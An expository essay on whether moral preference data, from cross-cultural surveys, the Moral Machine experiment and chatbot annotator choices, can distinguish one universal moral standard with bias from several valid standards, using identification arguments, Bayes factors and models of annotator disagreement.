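# Can preference data tell one shared moral standard from several?

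## The two hypotheses and what counts as preference data

People answer moral questions differently, often along cultural, religious and generational lines, and philosophers have argued since antiquity about what that variation implies. A moral standard is a rule or scale that determines which moral answers are correct. The universalist hypothesis is that one standard is valid for everyone and that departures from it are error or bias. The relativist hypothesis is that several standards are valid, each for some person or group, and that none is valid for all. The evidence first came from trade, travel and war, and later from anthropologists' fieldwork. Researchers now also have large records of what people choose, rank, rate or judge right, called preference data. It is an open question how far these data can be used to decide between the two hypotheses.

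Suppose a man in a market picks up a stranger's bag, believing it is his own, and carries it home. People in one community say he did almost nothing wrong because he didn't mean to steal, while people in another judge him by the stranger's loss and blame him as they would a thief. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, found differences of this kind when they put stories about physical harm, poisoning, theft and broken food taboos to people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, ranging from hunter-gatherers to herders and horticulturalists, and two were Western, in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine. The Western participants gave a person's intentions substantial weight. Across the ten societies that weight varied a great deal, and in some cases intentions played no role.

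Both hypotheses fit the recorded answers equally well. On the universalist hypothesis, there is a correct amount by which an honest mistake lessens blame, the same in every community, and at least one of the two communities has it wrong. Perhaps one overlooks how little the man could have known, or the other gives too little weight to the owner's loss out of sympathy for him. On the relativist hypothesis, the standard valid for one community counts intentions and the standard valid for the other does not, so both verdicts on the man can be correct.

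Wong defends a form of relativism in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, but he concedes that disagreement by itself is no reason to doubt that a single correct answer exists. There may be too little evidence to settle the matter, people may interpret the evidence through different frameworks, and they may hold a belief because their friends hold it or because it protects their self-esteem. (His example is a successful person who remembers struggling but not the help they received.) However, Wong denies that such failings explain away every important moral disagreement.

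### What people believe and what is valid

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) distinguishes two claims. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that deep and widespread moral disagreements exist across societies and are much more significant than any agreements. Metaethical relativism is the claim that the truth or justification of a moral judgement is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. "Polygamy is morally wrong" could then be true relative to one society and false relative to another, without being true or false outright. On a harmless reading, the claim about justification means only that two societies have different evidence. Relativists usually make the stronger claim that the societies differ over what counts as a justification and that there is no rational basis for resolving the difference.

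The same entry contrasts metaethical relativism with moral objectivism, which holds that moral judgements are ordinarily true or false in an absolute sense, that some of them are true, and that people are sometimes justified in accepting the true ones on evidence available to any reasonable and well-informed person. The universalist hypothesis does not require the last claim, because one standard could be valid for everyone even if nobody could find out what it requires. If nobody could, no collection of human answers, however large, could be trusted to lead to it.

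Descriptive relativism is still contested, although anthropologists' reports about polygamy, suicide as a requirement of honour, or punishments for blasphemy may make it look obvious. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral relativism* (1998), also by Wong, sets out the case against it, which starts from the fact that prohibitions on killing innocents and provisions for educating the young recur across cultures. The political philosopher Michael Walzer replied that such norms look alike only when worded very generally, and that societies differ over who counts as innocent. Other critics of descriptive relativism trace moral differences to religious beliefs or local conditions. Philosophers use the term "radical disagreement" only for disagreement that would remain if everyone were fully informed and reasoned without fault.

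Donald Davidson raised a different kind of doubt, which applies to any survey in more than one language. An interpreter who translates a foreign word as "tree" must assume that its speakers are mostly right about trees. If they seem to be wrong about trees often, it is more likely that the word means something else. Davidson thought the same holds for moral words, so a finding of extensive moral disagreement would be a sign of bad translation. One reply is that "wrong" may be more like "amusing" than like "tree", since nobody suspects a mistranslation just because two peoples find different things amusing.

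The descriptive and the metaethical claim vary independently, which gives four combinations.

Europeans of the colonial period commonly believed that moralities differ deeply and that only one, their own, is valid. A person can believe that moralities differ deeply and only one is valid without thinking their own is superior. For example, someone could hold that the two communities in the bag case differ fundamentally and that one of them is right, without knowing which.

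The familiar relativist position is that moral differences are deep and that several standards are valid. The American Anthropological Association adopted it in 1947, during the United Nations debate on human rights, when it stated that moral values are relative to cultures and that no culture's values can be shown to be better than another's.

Hans Küng's "global ethic" fits the case where moral agreement is broad and one standard is valid. Küng argued that the major religions share commitments to respect for life, distributive justice, truthfulness and the moral equality of men and women. Inferring universalism from this agreement requires the further claim that the religions agree because each has grasped something that holds for everybody.

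People could also agree broadly if there were several valid standards. Sharon Street argued in work of 2008 and 2010 that normative truth is always relative to a practical point of view, meaning what a particular agent already values. On her account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), different points of view may agree, but nothing in the nature of reason guarantees that they will. Suppose everyone alive condemns torture for fun. On this view, each person has reason not to torture because of their own values, while an imaginary Caligula who coherently valued suffering above all else would have reason to torture. A survey could therefore find perfect agreement even if each person were bound by a separate standard that depended on their own values, and a newcomer with different values would be bound by a different one.

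### What relativism leaves open

Metaethical relativism is a weaker claim than it is often taken to be. Stojanovic points out in *Relativism* that it requires only that some moral claims be true relative to one set of norms and false relative to another. It doesn't imply that every moral claim, even a defence of genocide, is true relative to some morality. Higher-order constraints may rule some moralities out, but relativists must then explain whether those constraints are absolute, which Stojanovic thinks may be the most pressing question they face. Wong takes a middle position of this kind, holding that more than one morality is true or most justified, but not all are. A society's acceptance of a practice also doesn't make the practice permissible. Stojanovic gives the example of female genital mutilation, where it takes a separate argument to get from the fact that a society accepts it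 to the claim that some genuinely moral set of norms permits it.

A group can be wrong by its own standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism allows for this by giving authority to the fundamental standards of a moral code, which may have implications that members haven't noticed or would deny. Bias, meaning a systematic departure of a person's answers from the standard that is valid for that person, is therefore possible under either hypothesis. Even a relativist cannot assume that a community's average answer matches its valid standard.

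Relativists also have to settle whose standard applies. Wong describes a scene from the film *A Great Wall* (1986), in which a Chinese American family visits relatives in China. The daughter of the Chinese household learns the concept of privacy from her American cousin and objects when her mother opens and reads her mail before handing it over. The mother cannot see why she should need permission to learn what is going on in her daughter's life. Suppose that the cousin now says that the mother acted wrongly. On appraiser relativism, the more common version, the standard of the person judging decides whether his remark is true, and by a standard that prizes privacy it probably is. On agent relativism the standard of the person whom he is judging decides, and by the mother's standard he is mistaken. A survey that only asks people about conduct within their own community cannot separate these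 versions, since the judge and the judged live under the same standard. (Philosophers of language divide relativism further, by whether the meaning of "wrong" shifts between speakers or only the truth of what they say.)

It is also difficult to decide how to group people. A person may belong to a religion and a nation with opposed values on abortion, and there is no neutral way to decide which memberships count. Researchers who sort respondents by country have chosen to count that membership over others, whether or not they meant to.

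Several positions fit neither hypothesis. A moral sceptic holds that nobody is ever justified in accepting or rejecting a moral judgement. An error theorist holds that moral judgements are meant to state truths but never do, much as an atheist regards assertions about God. Noncognitivists, who are usually taken to include expressivists, deny that moral judgements are meant to state truths at all. A. J. Ayer, for example, held that saying "Stealing money is wrong" is equivalent to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On any of these views, the people arguing about the man with the bag do not know a correct answer, whether a universal one or one for each community. Evidence against a single shared standard would therefore not be enough to establish that there are several valid ones.

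### One standard for everyone need not be independent of minds

Universalism, the view that one moral standard covers everybody, is different from moral realism, the thesis that moral facts exist objectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates "objectively" with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, and everyone could be wrong about that, but whether it is worth $1,000 depends on what people think. The dispute over realism is about which of these two facts a moral fact resembles.

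Kantian constructivists accept universalism but reject realism, at least in its usual form. They hold that moral truths are produced by correct reasoning about what to do and do not exist before it. Christine Korsgaard argues, roughly, that a person who deliberates confers value on the ends she chooses, and in doing so must value her own capacity for rational choice. Other people have the same capacity, so to be consistent she must value it in them too. The resulting obligations bind every rational agent, including a Mafioso with different loyalties. Critics object that the argument relies on a realist premise about the value of humanity. But if the argument works, it establishes a single standard for everyone without requiring any moral fact independent of rational agents.

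The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral subjectivism versus moral relativism* gives a simpler case, Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, which makes moral truth depend on the reactions of one idealised mind. Because that mind is the same for every speaker, "Stealing is wrong" cannot be true when John says it and false when Jenny does. Conversely, someone who believes that people of different castes have different duties because the universe is simply built that way is both a relativist and a realist.

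The word "objectivism" does not mark this difference, because the encyclopedia's entry on relativism uses it for absolute truth and the entry on anti-realism uses it for independence from minds. "Universalism" is safer, though economists such as Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, use it for a personal trait, altruism that does not vary with the recipient's group, rather than a claim about moral truth.

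### From preferences to moral judgements

If Jane says she prefers tea and Eric says he prefers coffee, both can be telling the truth, and a café could satisfy both. If Jane thinks that eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it, the situation seems different. On the realist account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), their beliefs cannot both be true, as when one person believes that the Earth is older than four thousand years and another denies it. Noncognitivists cannot say this, since they do not think that moral convictions are beliefs. They can still distinguish the dispute from a difference in taste by describing it as a clash of attitudes, in which Jane wants nobody to eat meat and Eric wants people to be free to, so they cannot both get what they want.

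A record of what people prefer therefore doesn't by itself show what they judge right. Cappelen and colleagues asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide a hypothetical $1,000 between two other people, for example a friend and a stranger, keeping none for themselves. The average share for strangers ranged from around 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia. A respondent who gave most of the money to the friend may have thought that loyalty required it. Or she may have thought an even split was morally better but favored her friend out of affection. She would divide the money the same way in both cases, but only in the first would the division express a moral standard that could conflict with someone else's.

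Some kinds of record allow more such readings than others. The main kinds are easiest to compare on a single case, so this section uses the man with the bag.

| Kind of record | What a respondent might do |
|---|---|
| Choice | Decide whether to fine the man or let him go |
| Ranking | Put an honest mistake, a careless one and a theft in order of badness |
| Rating | Score the act for wrongness from 1 to 7 |
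| Repeated answers | Score the same act again a month later |
| Reasons | Explain the score in her own words |
| Statement about moral truth | Say whether two people who disagree about the man could both be right |

For the rating, respondents are asked directly for a moral judgement, while the decision about the fine may also reflect pity, habit or worry about what the neighbours will think. Repeated answers show whether a difference between two people persists when they face the same question again or only reflects a passing mood. Unlike the other responses, the response to the statement about moral truth records the respondent's opinion about relativism itself.

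### Identification

How much any of these records could establish is partly a statistical question, and an ordinary thermometer is enough to introduce it. Suppose that one on the wall of a room reads 23 °C. The room may be at 23 °C and the thermometer accurate, or the room may be at 21 °C and the thermometer two degrees too high. Write *t* for the true temperature, *b* for the constant error of the instrument and *e* for random jitter that averages out to zero. Each reading is then

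reading = *t* + *b* + *e*.

Taking more readings reduces the effect of the jitter, but even an observer with unlimited readings would learn only the sum *t* + *b*, not *t* itself. If the jitter behaves the same way for every pair of values with the same sum, such as 23 + 0 and 21 + 2, then all those pairs give any possible series of readings the same probability.

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent for a kind of data when every possible data set of that kind has the same probability under both. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix its value. Readings from the wall identify *t* + *b* but not *t*. A larger sample reduces noise but doesn't separate *t* from *b*.

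The observer can check the thermometer by putting it in melting ice, which is at 0 °C. If it reads 2 °C, it reads two degrees too high at that point. If she also assumes that the error is the same at room temperature, then a reading of 23 °C in the room means the room is at 21 °C. To make this correction, she needs a reference point whose temperature she knows without relying on the thermometer, and an assumption about how the error carries over from the ice to the room.

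In the moral case, the valid standard replaces *t* and bias replaces *b*. Two communities that give the man with the bag different average ratings are like two thermometers reading 21 °C and 23 °C. The universalist thinks both hang in the same room and at least one is faulty, while the relativist thinks they may hang in different rooms. It is much less clear what would serve as the melting ice. It would have to be a moral question for which the universalist and the relativist agreed, before looking at the ratings, on the correct answer for the people answering.

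## Why one standard with bias and several standards predict the same answers

Without a moral counterpart to melting ice, a researcher comparing two communities has only their answers. Suppose the communities in the bag case are called Hill and River, and many people in each score two acts for wrongness from 0 to 10. In one act the man takes the stranger's bag by mistake, and in the other he steals it. Hill people give the mistake an average of 2 and the theft an average of 6. River people, who judge mainly by the stranger's loss, give them averages of 4 and 5.

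Write *i* for the act and *g* for the community. On the universalist hypothesis,

answer = θ_i + b_gi + noise,

where θ_i is the correct score for act *i*, the same for everyone, and b_gi is the bias of community *g* on that act. On the relativist hypothesis,

answer = θ_gi + noise,

where θ_gi is the correct score for act *i* by the standard valid for community *g*. (Relativists can allow for bias as well, but adding it to their model would not change the argument.)

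Now take any version of the universalist model, with any correct scores and any biases, and set

θ_gi = θ_i + b_gi.

The relativist model then predicts the same average for each act in each community. If the noise also behaves the same way in both models, every possible set of answers has the same probability under both. Conversely, starting from any relativist model, a universalist can choose any correct scores θ_i and count the remainder, θ_gi − θ_i, as bias. The two hypotheses are therefore observationally equivalent for these ratings. Here are four ways to account for the averages from Hill and River. Each pair of numbers gives the mistake first and the theft second.

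| Reading | Correct scores | Bias in Hill | Bias in River |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard, and Hill has it right | 2, 6 | 0, 0 | +2, −1 |
| One standard, and River has it right | 4, 5 | −2, +1 | 0, 0 |
| One standard, and both have it wrong | 3, 9 | −1, −3 | +1, −4 |
| Two standards | Hill 2, 6; River 4, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In every row, the correct scores and the biases add up to the recorded averages. Infinitely many other rows would also fit. In one of them, the correct scores are 10 and 0, which would mean that an honest mistake is terrible, theft is harmless, and both communities rank the two acts in the wrong order.

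More respondents would not help, because they would only make the averages more precise, and all four rows predict the same averages. Asking about more acts doesn't help either, because each new act adds an unknown correct score and an unknown bias for every community. The same argument applies to choices. If respondents decide whether to fine the man, the sum θ_i + b_gi determines the probability of a fine instead of an average score, and the same substitution leaves that probability unchanged.

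Economists who work with recorded choices constantly face this problem. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls identification the defining challenge of econometrics. He contrasts econometricians with researchers who train algorithms in simulators and so control the process that generates their data. Researchers who survey real villages cannot switch off River's bias to see how the answers change, as they could if they had programmed Hill and River themselves.

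### A test for constant bias

The universalist model is flexible because it has more unknowns than there are averages to explain. With *G* communities and *I* acts, there are *G* × *I* averages. The relativist model has one unknown for each average. The universalist model has one bias for each average plus one correct score for each act, for a total of *G* × *I* + *I* unknowns.

A universalist can give up some of this freedom by supposing that each community has a single bias, which shifts all its answers by the same amount. Perhaps River people are simply harsher than Hill people about everything. The model then has *I* correct scores and *G* biases. One of these unknowns is redundant, since raising every correct score by a point and lowering every bias by a point leaves all the predictions as they were. That leaves *I* + *G* − 1 unknowns, and the number of averages exceeds it by

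*GI* − (*I* + *G* − 1) = (*G* − 1)(*I* − 1).

If bias is constant across acts, the averages must satisfy certain independent relations, or testable restrictions. With two communities and two acts, the only restriction is that the gap between the communities must be the same for both acts. With ten societies and four kinds of story, as in the study of intentions by Barrett and colleagues, there would be 27 restrictions.

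Suppose River people had scored the mistake 4 and the theft 8. Hill's scores are 2 and 6, so the gap is 2 points for both acts and constant bias passes the test. Hill may be right and River 2 points too harsh, River may be right and Hill 2 points too lenient, or the correct scores may be 3 and 7, with each community off by a point. The level of the correct scores remains unknown, but in each case the theft is 4 points worse than the mistake. Assuming constant bias therefore identifies the difference between the acts, which the unrestricted model does not.

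Passing the test does not refute relativism, because valid standards could also differ by a constant. River might be a poor place where losing a bag can ruin a family, and the standard valid there might be 2 points stricter about every way of taking a bag. Relativists say that several standards are valid, but they don't have to say that the standards differ irregularly.

With the original scores of 4 and 5, River is 2 points above Hill on the mistake and 1 point below it on the theft. No constant bias could produce both gaps, so if they are too large to be sampling error, the constant-bias model is false. The universalist hypothesis survives, because River people may have a bias that depends on the act. For example, they may pay too little attention to what the man intended, which would make them too harsh on the mistake and too lenient on the theft. The variation that Barrett and colleagues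 found in the weight of intentions is a pattern of this kind. It counts against a constant bias for each society, but it is compatible with one valid standard and with several. (Some of the pattern could even come from the scale. If River people avoid its ends, their two scores will lie closer together than their opinions do.)

### Matching priors and the Bayes factor

Bayesian statisticians compare two hypotheses by how probable each makes the data. The ratio of these probabilities is the Bayes factor. Multiplying the odds between the hypotheses before seeing the data by the Bayes factor gives the odds afterwards. Because each hypothesis contains unknown quantities, such as the biases, statisticians average the probability of the data over their possible values. They weight each value by a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible the values are before anyone looks at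 the data.

Hierarchical models are a common way to set up such priors when groups differ but also resemble one another. For the villages, a hierarchical model would be

θ_gi = μ_i + δ_gi, with δ_gi drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.

Here μ_i is a common centre for act *i* and δ_gi is community *g*'s deviation from it. A universalist can call the centre the moral truth and the deviations bias, while a relativist can call the centre shared human nature and the deviations differences between local standards. The equation is the same under both interpretations. If both sides also use the same prior for the centre, the deviations and the noise, they calculate the same probability for every possible data set, so the Bayes factor is exactly 1. Someone who began by thinking universalism three times as likely as relativism should still think so after a million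 answers.

The Bayes factor can move away from 1 if the two sides start with different priors. Suppose a researcher has asked enough people to know almost exactly that the gap between Hill and River on the mistake is 2 points. A universalist who expects people to be fairly good at moral judgement might have given the gap a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A relativist who expects local standards to vary widely might have used a normal prior with the same mean but a standard deviation of 3. The observed gap is then about twice as probable on the relativist's model as on the universalist's, and a gap of 3 points would have been about 18 times as probable.

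But the expectations could just as well be reversed. A universalist who thinks moral error is widespread may choose a standard deviation of 3, while a relativist who thinks human nature keeps local standards close together may choose 1. The same gap of 2 points would then favour universalism by two to one. In both calculations, the data favour whichever side expected larger differences. Universalism only requires one standard to be valid, however well people follow it, and relativism does not specify how far apart the valid standards are. Anyone who reports a Bayes factor that favours one side therefore needs an independent reason to expect bias to be smaller, or larger, than the differences between valid standards.

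### The Moral Machine, read both ways

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016 to map moral preferences across the world. It asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and somebody must die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported on 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

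Each dilemma offered two outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved, and the visitor clicked on the one she preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the software drew the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, two for each of six contrasts between the potential victims: sex, age, fitness, social status, number, and species (humans or pets). It also randomly varied who would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, which made nine factors in all. A visitor almost never saw the same dilemma twice, so the records contain practically no repeated answers.

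Awad and colleagues estimated how much each factor changed the probability that respondents would spare a character, averaging over all the other features of the dilemma. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. The strongest of the nine preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their scores were on the nine factors, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and many European countries, and the Eastern one included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consisted of Latin American countries, France and some territories with a history of French rule. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster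 and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in all three clusters gave about the same weight to whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Since the gaps between clusters varied from factor to factor, a single bias per cluster, constant across factors, could not explain them.

The respondents chose to visit the website, so they did not represent their countries' populations, but even perfect samples would have been consistent with either one standard with bias or several standards. Awad and colleagues noted that the preference for the young was weaker in collectivist cultures, which emphasise respect for older people. A relativist can say that age rightly counts for less where the valid standard honours the old. A universalist can say that age has one correct weight everywhere, and that deference to the old distorts judgement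 in some countries or a cult of youth distorts it in others.

Explanations of the differences can be read in the same two ways. In countries with more economic inequality, respondents treated characters of high and low status more unequally. Awad and colleagues suggested that people who regularly encounter inequality may absorb it into their moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may shape both how much inequality a country tolerates and how its people answer. Both suggestions describe what causes the answers, and so fit either reading, even if the first may sound more like bias and the second more like a local standard. Growing up among rich and poor could corrupt someone's judgement, or it could teach her what her society's standard requires. Norms can also be mistaken if there is one standard for everyone.

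A worldwide average need not be correct either, even if universalism is true. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving proposed that cars should not distinguish between victims by personal features such as age. If the commission was right about what morality requires, the 49-point advantage for the young is an error made by humanity as a whole. In the hierarchical model, a bias that all groups share becomes part of the centre μ_i and does not appear in the deviations δ_gi. A universalist who calls the centre the truth assumes that the biases of different groups cancel out.

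In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to Moral Machine data. They described the characters by 18 abstract features, such as being old, female or a doctor, and gave each respondent a weight for each feature. An outcome's value to a respondent was the weighted sum of the features of the characters it saved, and the difference in value between the two outcomes determined the probability that she would choose to swerve. The model drew each respondent's weights from a normal distribution around her group's average weights, which they called the group norm. For example, they estimated the Danish norm from 1,287 decisions by 99 respondents.

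The model also gave the group norm a normal distribution, but Kim and colleagues set its centre to zero, so every feature had the same expected weight before any answers were included. Since they fitted one group at a time, they never estimated a worldwide centre. A researcher could estimate one by fitting many countries together. This would produce the hierarchical model of the previous section, and its parts could still be named in either of the two ways. The same choice of names arises within a country. If a Danish respondent's weights differ from the Danish norm, she could be in error about a standard that binds all Danes, or she could have a standard of her own.

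Kim and colleagues tested their model on groups of 4 to 128 respondents by fitting it to each respondent's first eight decisions and predicting the other five. The model's predictions improved as the groups grew, while those of a rival model that treated each person in isolation did not. This shows that learning about some members of a group helps to predict the answers of others. The result fits both hypotheses, because people in the same group could share either a bias or a standard.

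Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, accepted the model as a summary of cultural preferences but objected to inferring what is moral from it. They gave the example of a culture that assigns less value to members of an ethnic minority. A model fitted to that culture's answers would reproduce the lower value, and leaving ethnicity out of the dilemmas, as the Moral Machine's designers had done, would itself be an ethical choice. They also pointed out that "utility" in such a model measures only what people prefer, whereas utilitarian philosophers use the word for something valuable in itself, such as happiness. The objection should matter as much to a relativist as to a universalist, because a group's average preference can differ from the standard valid for that group.

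### Whether simplicity can decide

When two theories fit the same observations, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a policy known as Occam's razor. Having one standard instead of several doesn't necessarily make universalism simpler, because the universalist also has to describe the biases. For Hill and River, she needs two correct scores and four biases, while the relativist needs only four correct scores. If the universalist assumes that bias is constant, the relativist can assume that the two standards differ by a constant, and both then need three numbers.

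A person might also prefer simple explanations of human behaviour in general, and machine learning theorists have studied whether this preference could separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would infer that she wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work, but she could also have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

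Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this kind of ambiguity is general. They described a person by a reward function *R*, which says how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. They assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation could not help.

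Results of this kind usually weaken once simpler explanations count as more probable, and Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that happens here. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Three absurd explanations each need only a few more lines than a program for the behaviour itself. The person may want nothing and just happen to behave as she does, she may want only to do exactly what she does and always succeed, or she may want to avoid doing exactly what she does and always fail. Any other explanation must also generate the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the program for the behaviour itself.

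Simplicity also fails to distinguish a set of goals from its opposite. Reversing the sign of every value in the reward function, and having the planner reverse the signs again before it acts, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds at most two short instructions to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and must either fold or call, which would make both players show their cards. She calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that his cards are even better.

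Moral answers divide into a standard and a bias, just as behaviour divides into goals and a planner. The parallel is imperfect because Alice's goals are her own, whereas a universal standard could be valid for her whatever she wants. But it explains why it is hard to use simplicity to rule out the absurd possibility that Hill and River both have morality backwards. A standard on which theft is wrong, together with people who mostly recognise this, takes about as long to describe as a standard on which theft is right, together with people who systematically invert the standard.

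Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, but did not prove, that the explanation most people would accept as reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable account has to describe each bias exactly, which takes a lot of information. In one experiment, for example, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both within and between cultures, and the same person may change her mind when someone argues with her. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that a division of behaviour into goals and faults contains information about whoever makes the division as well as the behaviour.

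The absurd explanations are short because they add little to a program for the behaviour, but the shortest such program might itself work through the person's real goals and faults. The reasonable explanation would then be the simplest, however long it was, and each absurd one would be slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much. Someone could explain the whole history of the universe by a "law" that lists everything that happens, but physicists do not conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature. One answer is that physicists can stop at predicting what happens, whereas separating goals from faults is a further step after all the behaviour has been predicted. The problem of opposite goals also remains, since simplicity would at best break a near-tie by a few symbols.

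Closing the gap would be important for psychology but would not settle the dispute between universalists and relativists. Suppose simplicity did lead researchers to the process that produces River people's answers, and that process was a lesson from their grandparents that a loss is a loss. A universalist and a relativist could both accept that account and still disagree about whether the lesson taught River people a valid standard or led them away from one. Adding either claim would lengthen the account by about a sentence, so simplicity would not favor either. Someone may still argue, on philosophical grounds rather than from the preference data, that a world with one valid standard is simpler than a world with many. A relativist could reply, also without relying on the data, that it is simpler still to have no standard beyond those that communities already have.

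Later researchers in machine learning have mostly accepted the impossibility result and looked for assumptions to get around it. Shah and colleagues simulated agents that moved around a grid collecting rewards and had known biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. They then trained a neural network to work out how the agents planned. Assuming only that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks was not enough, because an agent that pursues its rewards perfectly still looks like one that perfectly avoids the opposite rewards. They therefore also assumed either that the agents were close to optimal or that the researcher knew their rewards in some tasks. Learning the bias then sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed the gain. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) similarly argues that escaping the impossibility result requires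 some assumption about what good decisions look like, though this assumption can be weaker than perfect rationality.

### The limits of the equivalence

The two hypotheses predict the same answers but differ in meaning. Suppose River people punish the man for his honest mistake. If one standard is valid for everyone and Hill is right about it, they treat him unjustly and have a reason to stop, even if nobody in River ever notices. If River has a valid standard of its own that calls for the punishment, they have no such reason. The argument so far covers only people's choices and their ratings of acts, and it leaves open whether other evidence or philosophical argument could separate the hypotheses.

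The equivalence also depends on letting bias take any value for any community and act. Universalists who rule out some patterns of bias in advance, as the constant-bias model does, make predictions that could be false. The same is true of relativists who limit how far valid standards can differ. But a limit on bias is an assumption about how people go wrong, and scores like those from Hill and River cannot support it unless we already know which scores are wrong.

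## What choices, repeated answers, abstentions and rankings each reveal

The comparison of Hill and River assumed that each community's average answer was known and that noise had averaged out. But many large collections of preference data have only one choice per person on each question. Such data can show how often people choose each option, but not whether two people who chose differently would do so again. If a woman in River blames the man with the bag today but would excuse him tomorrow, she may not differ from the people of Hill in any lasting way that either hypothesis needs to explain. Questions that collect more information from each person can show whether a difference lasts.

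### Forced choices between two answers

Companies that train chatbots collect preference data on a large scale. In the usual procedure, which Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, describe, a language model produces two responses to the same prompt and a person, called an annotator, picks the one she prefers. Developers then look for a reward function *r*, which gives each response a score, such that the scores account for the choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which

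probability of choosing A over B = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and the higher-scoring response wins more often as the gap between scores grows. Standard methods fit one reward function to everybody and ignore who made each choice. Using a single function resembles the universalist hypothesis, but developers do it for convenience, and the scores measure what annotators prefer, not what is valid.

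Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much the man with the bag is to blame. Response A is that he is hardly to blame, because he made an honest mistake. Response B is that he is as much to blame as a thief, because the stranger lost the bag either way. Each annotator must choose one response, and 70 percent choose A. Perhaps 30 percent of them firmly believe B. Perhaps they all lean towards A but would each pick B three times in ten. Or perhaps many of them have no view and picked a response because they had to.

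### Three quantities behind one percentage

Saravanan, Salla and Kota gave each of these possibilities its own quantity in a workshop paper, *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026). In their model every annotator has a stable type *z*, which stands for anything lasting about her that affects her answers. Each time she considers a question, she prefers A, prefers B, or has no strict preference. Write *a*(*z*) for the probability that she has no strict preference, and *m*(*z*) for the probability that she prefers A minus the probability that she prefers B. Someone who always prefers A has *m* = 1, and someone who is as likely to prefer either has *m* = 0. Across the population,

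- μ, the aggregate preference, is the average of *m*(*z*);
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of *m*(*z*);
- α is the average of *a*(*z*), the share of answers with no strict preference behind them.

An annotator with no strict preference still has to choose, and the model assumes that she tosses a fair coin. The share choosing A is then (1 + μ)/2, so a share of 70 percent means that μ = 0.4. Forced choices fix μ and nothing else. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the same share is compatible with every non-negative α and τ that satisfy

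α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²,

and with no others.

Both limits hold because a person who lacks a strict preference a fraction *a*(*z*) of the time cannot lean either way by more than 1 − *a*(*z*), so |*m*(*z*)| ≤ 1 − *a*(*z*). Averaging over people gives the limit on α, |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Since *m*(*z*) lies between −1 and 1, its square is no larger than its absolute value, so the average of *m*(*z*)² is also at most 1 − α. That average equals τ + μ², so the limit on τ is τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². Mixing a population in which everyone is alike with one in which people are as firmly divided as α allows can produce every value within these limits.

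With μ = 0.4, α can be anything up to 0.6, and τ can reach 0.84 if α is zero. All five populations below would produce the 70 percent.

| Population | τ | α | Choose A when forced | Contradict themselves when forced twice | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A 70% of the time and B 30% | 0 | 0 | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| Everyone prefers A 50% of the time, B 10% and neither 40% | 0 | 0.4 | 70% | 42% | 40% |
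| 50% always prefer A, 10% always prefer B, and 40% waver between preferring A and preferring B | 0.44 | 0 | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% always prefer A, 10% always prefer B, and 40% never prefer either | 0.44 | 0.4 | 70% | 20% | 40% |
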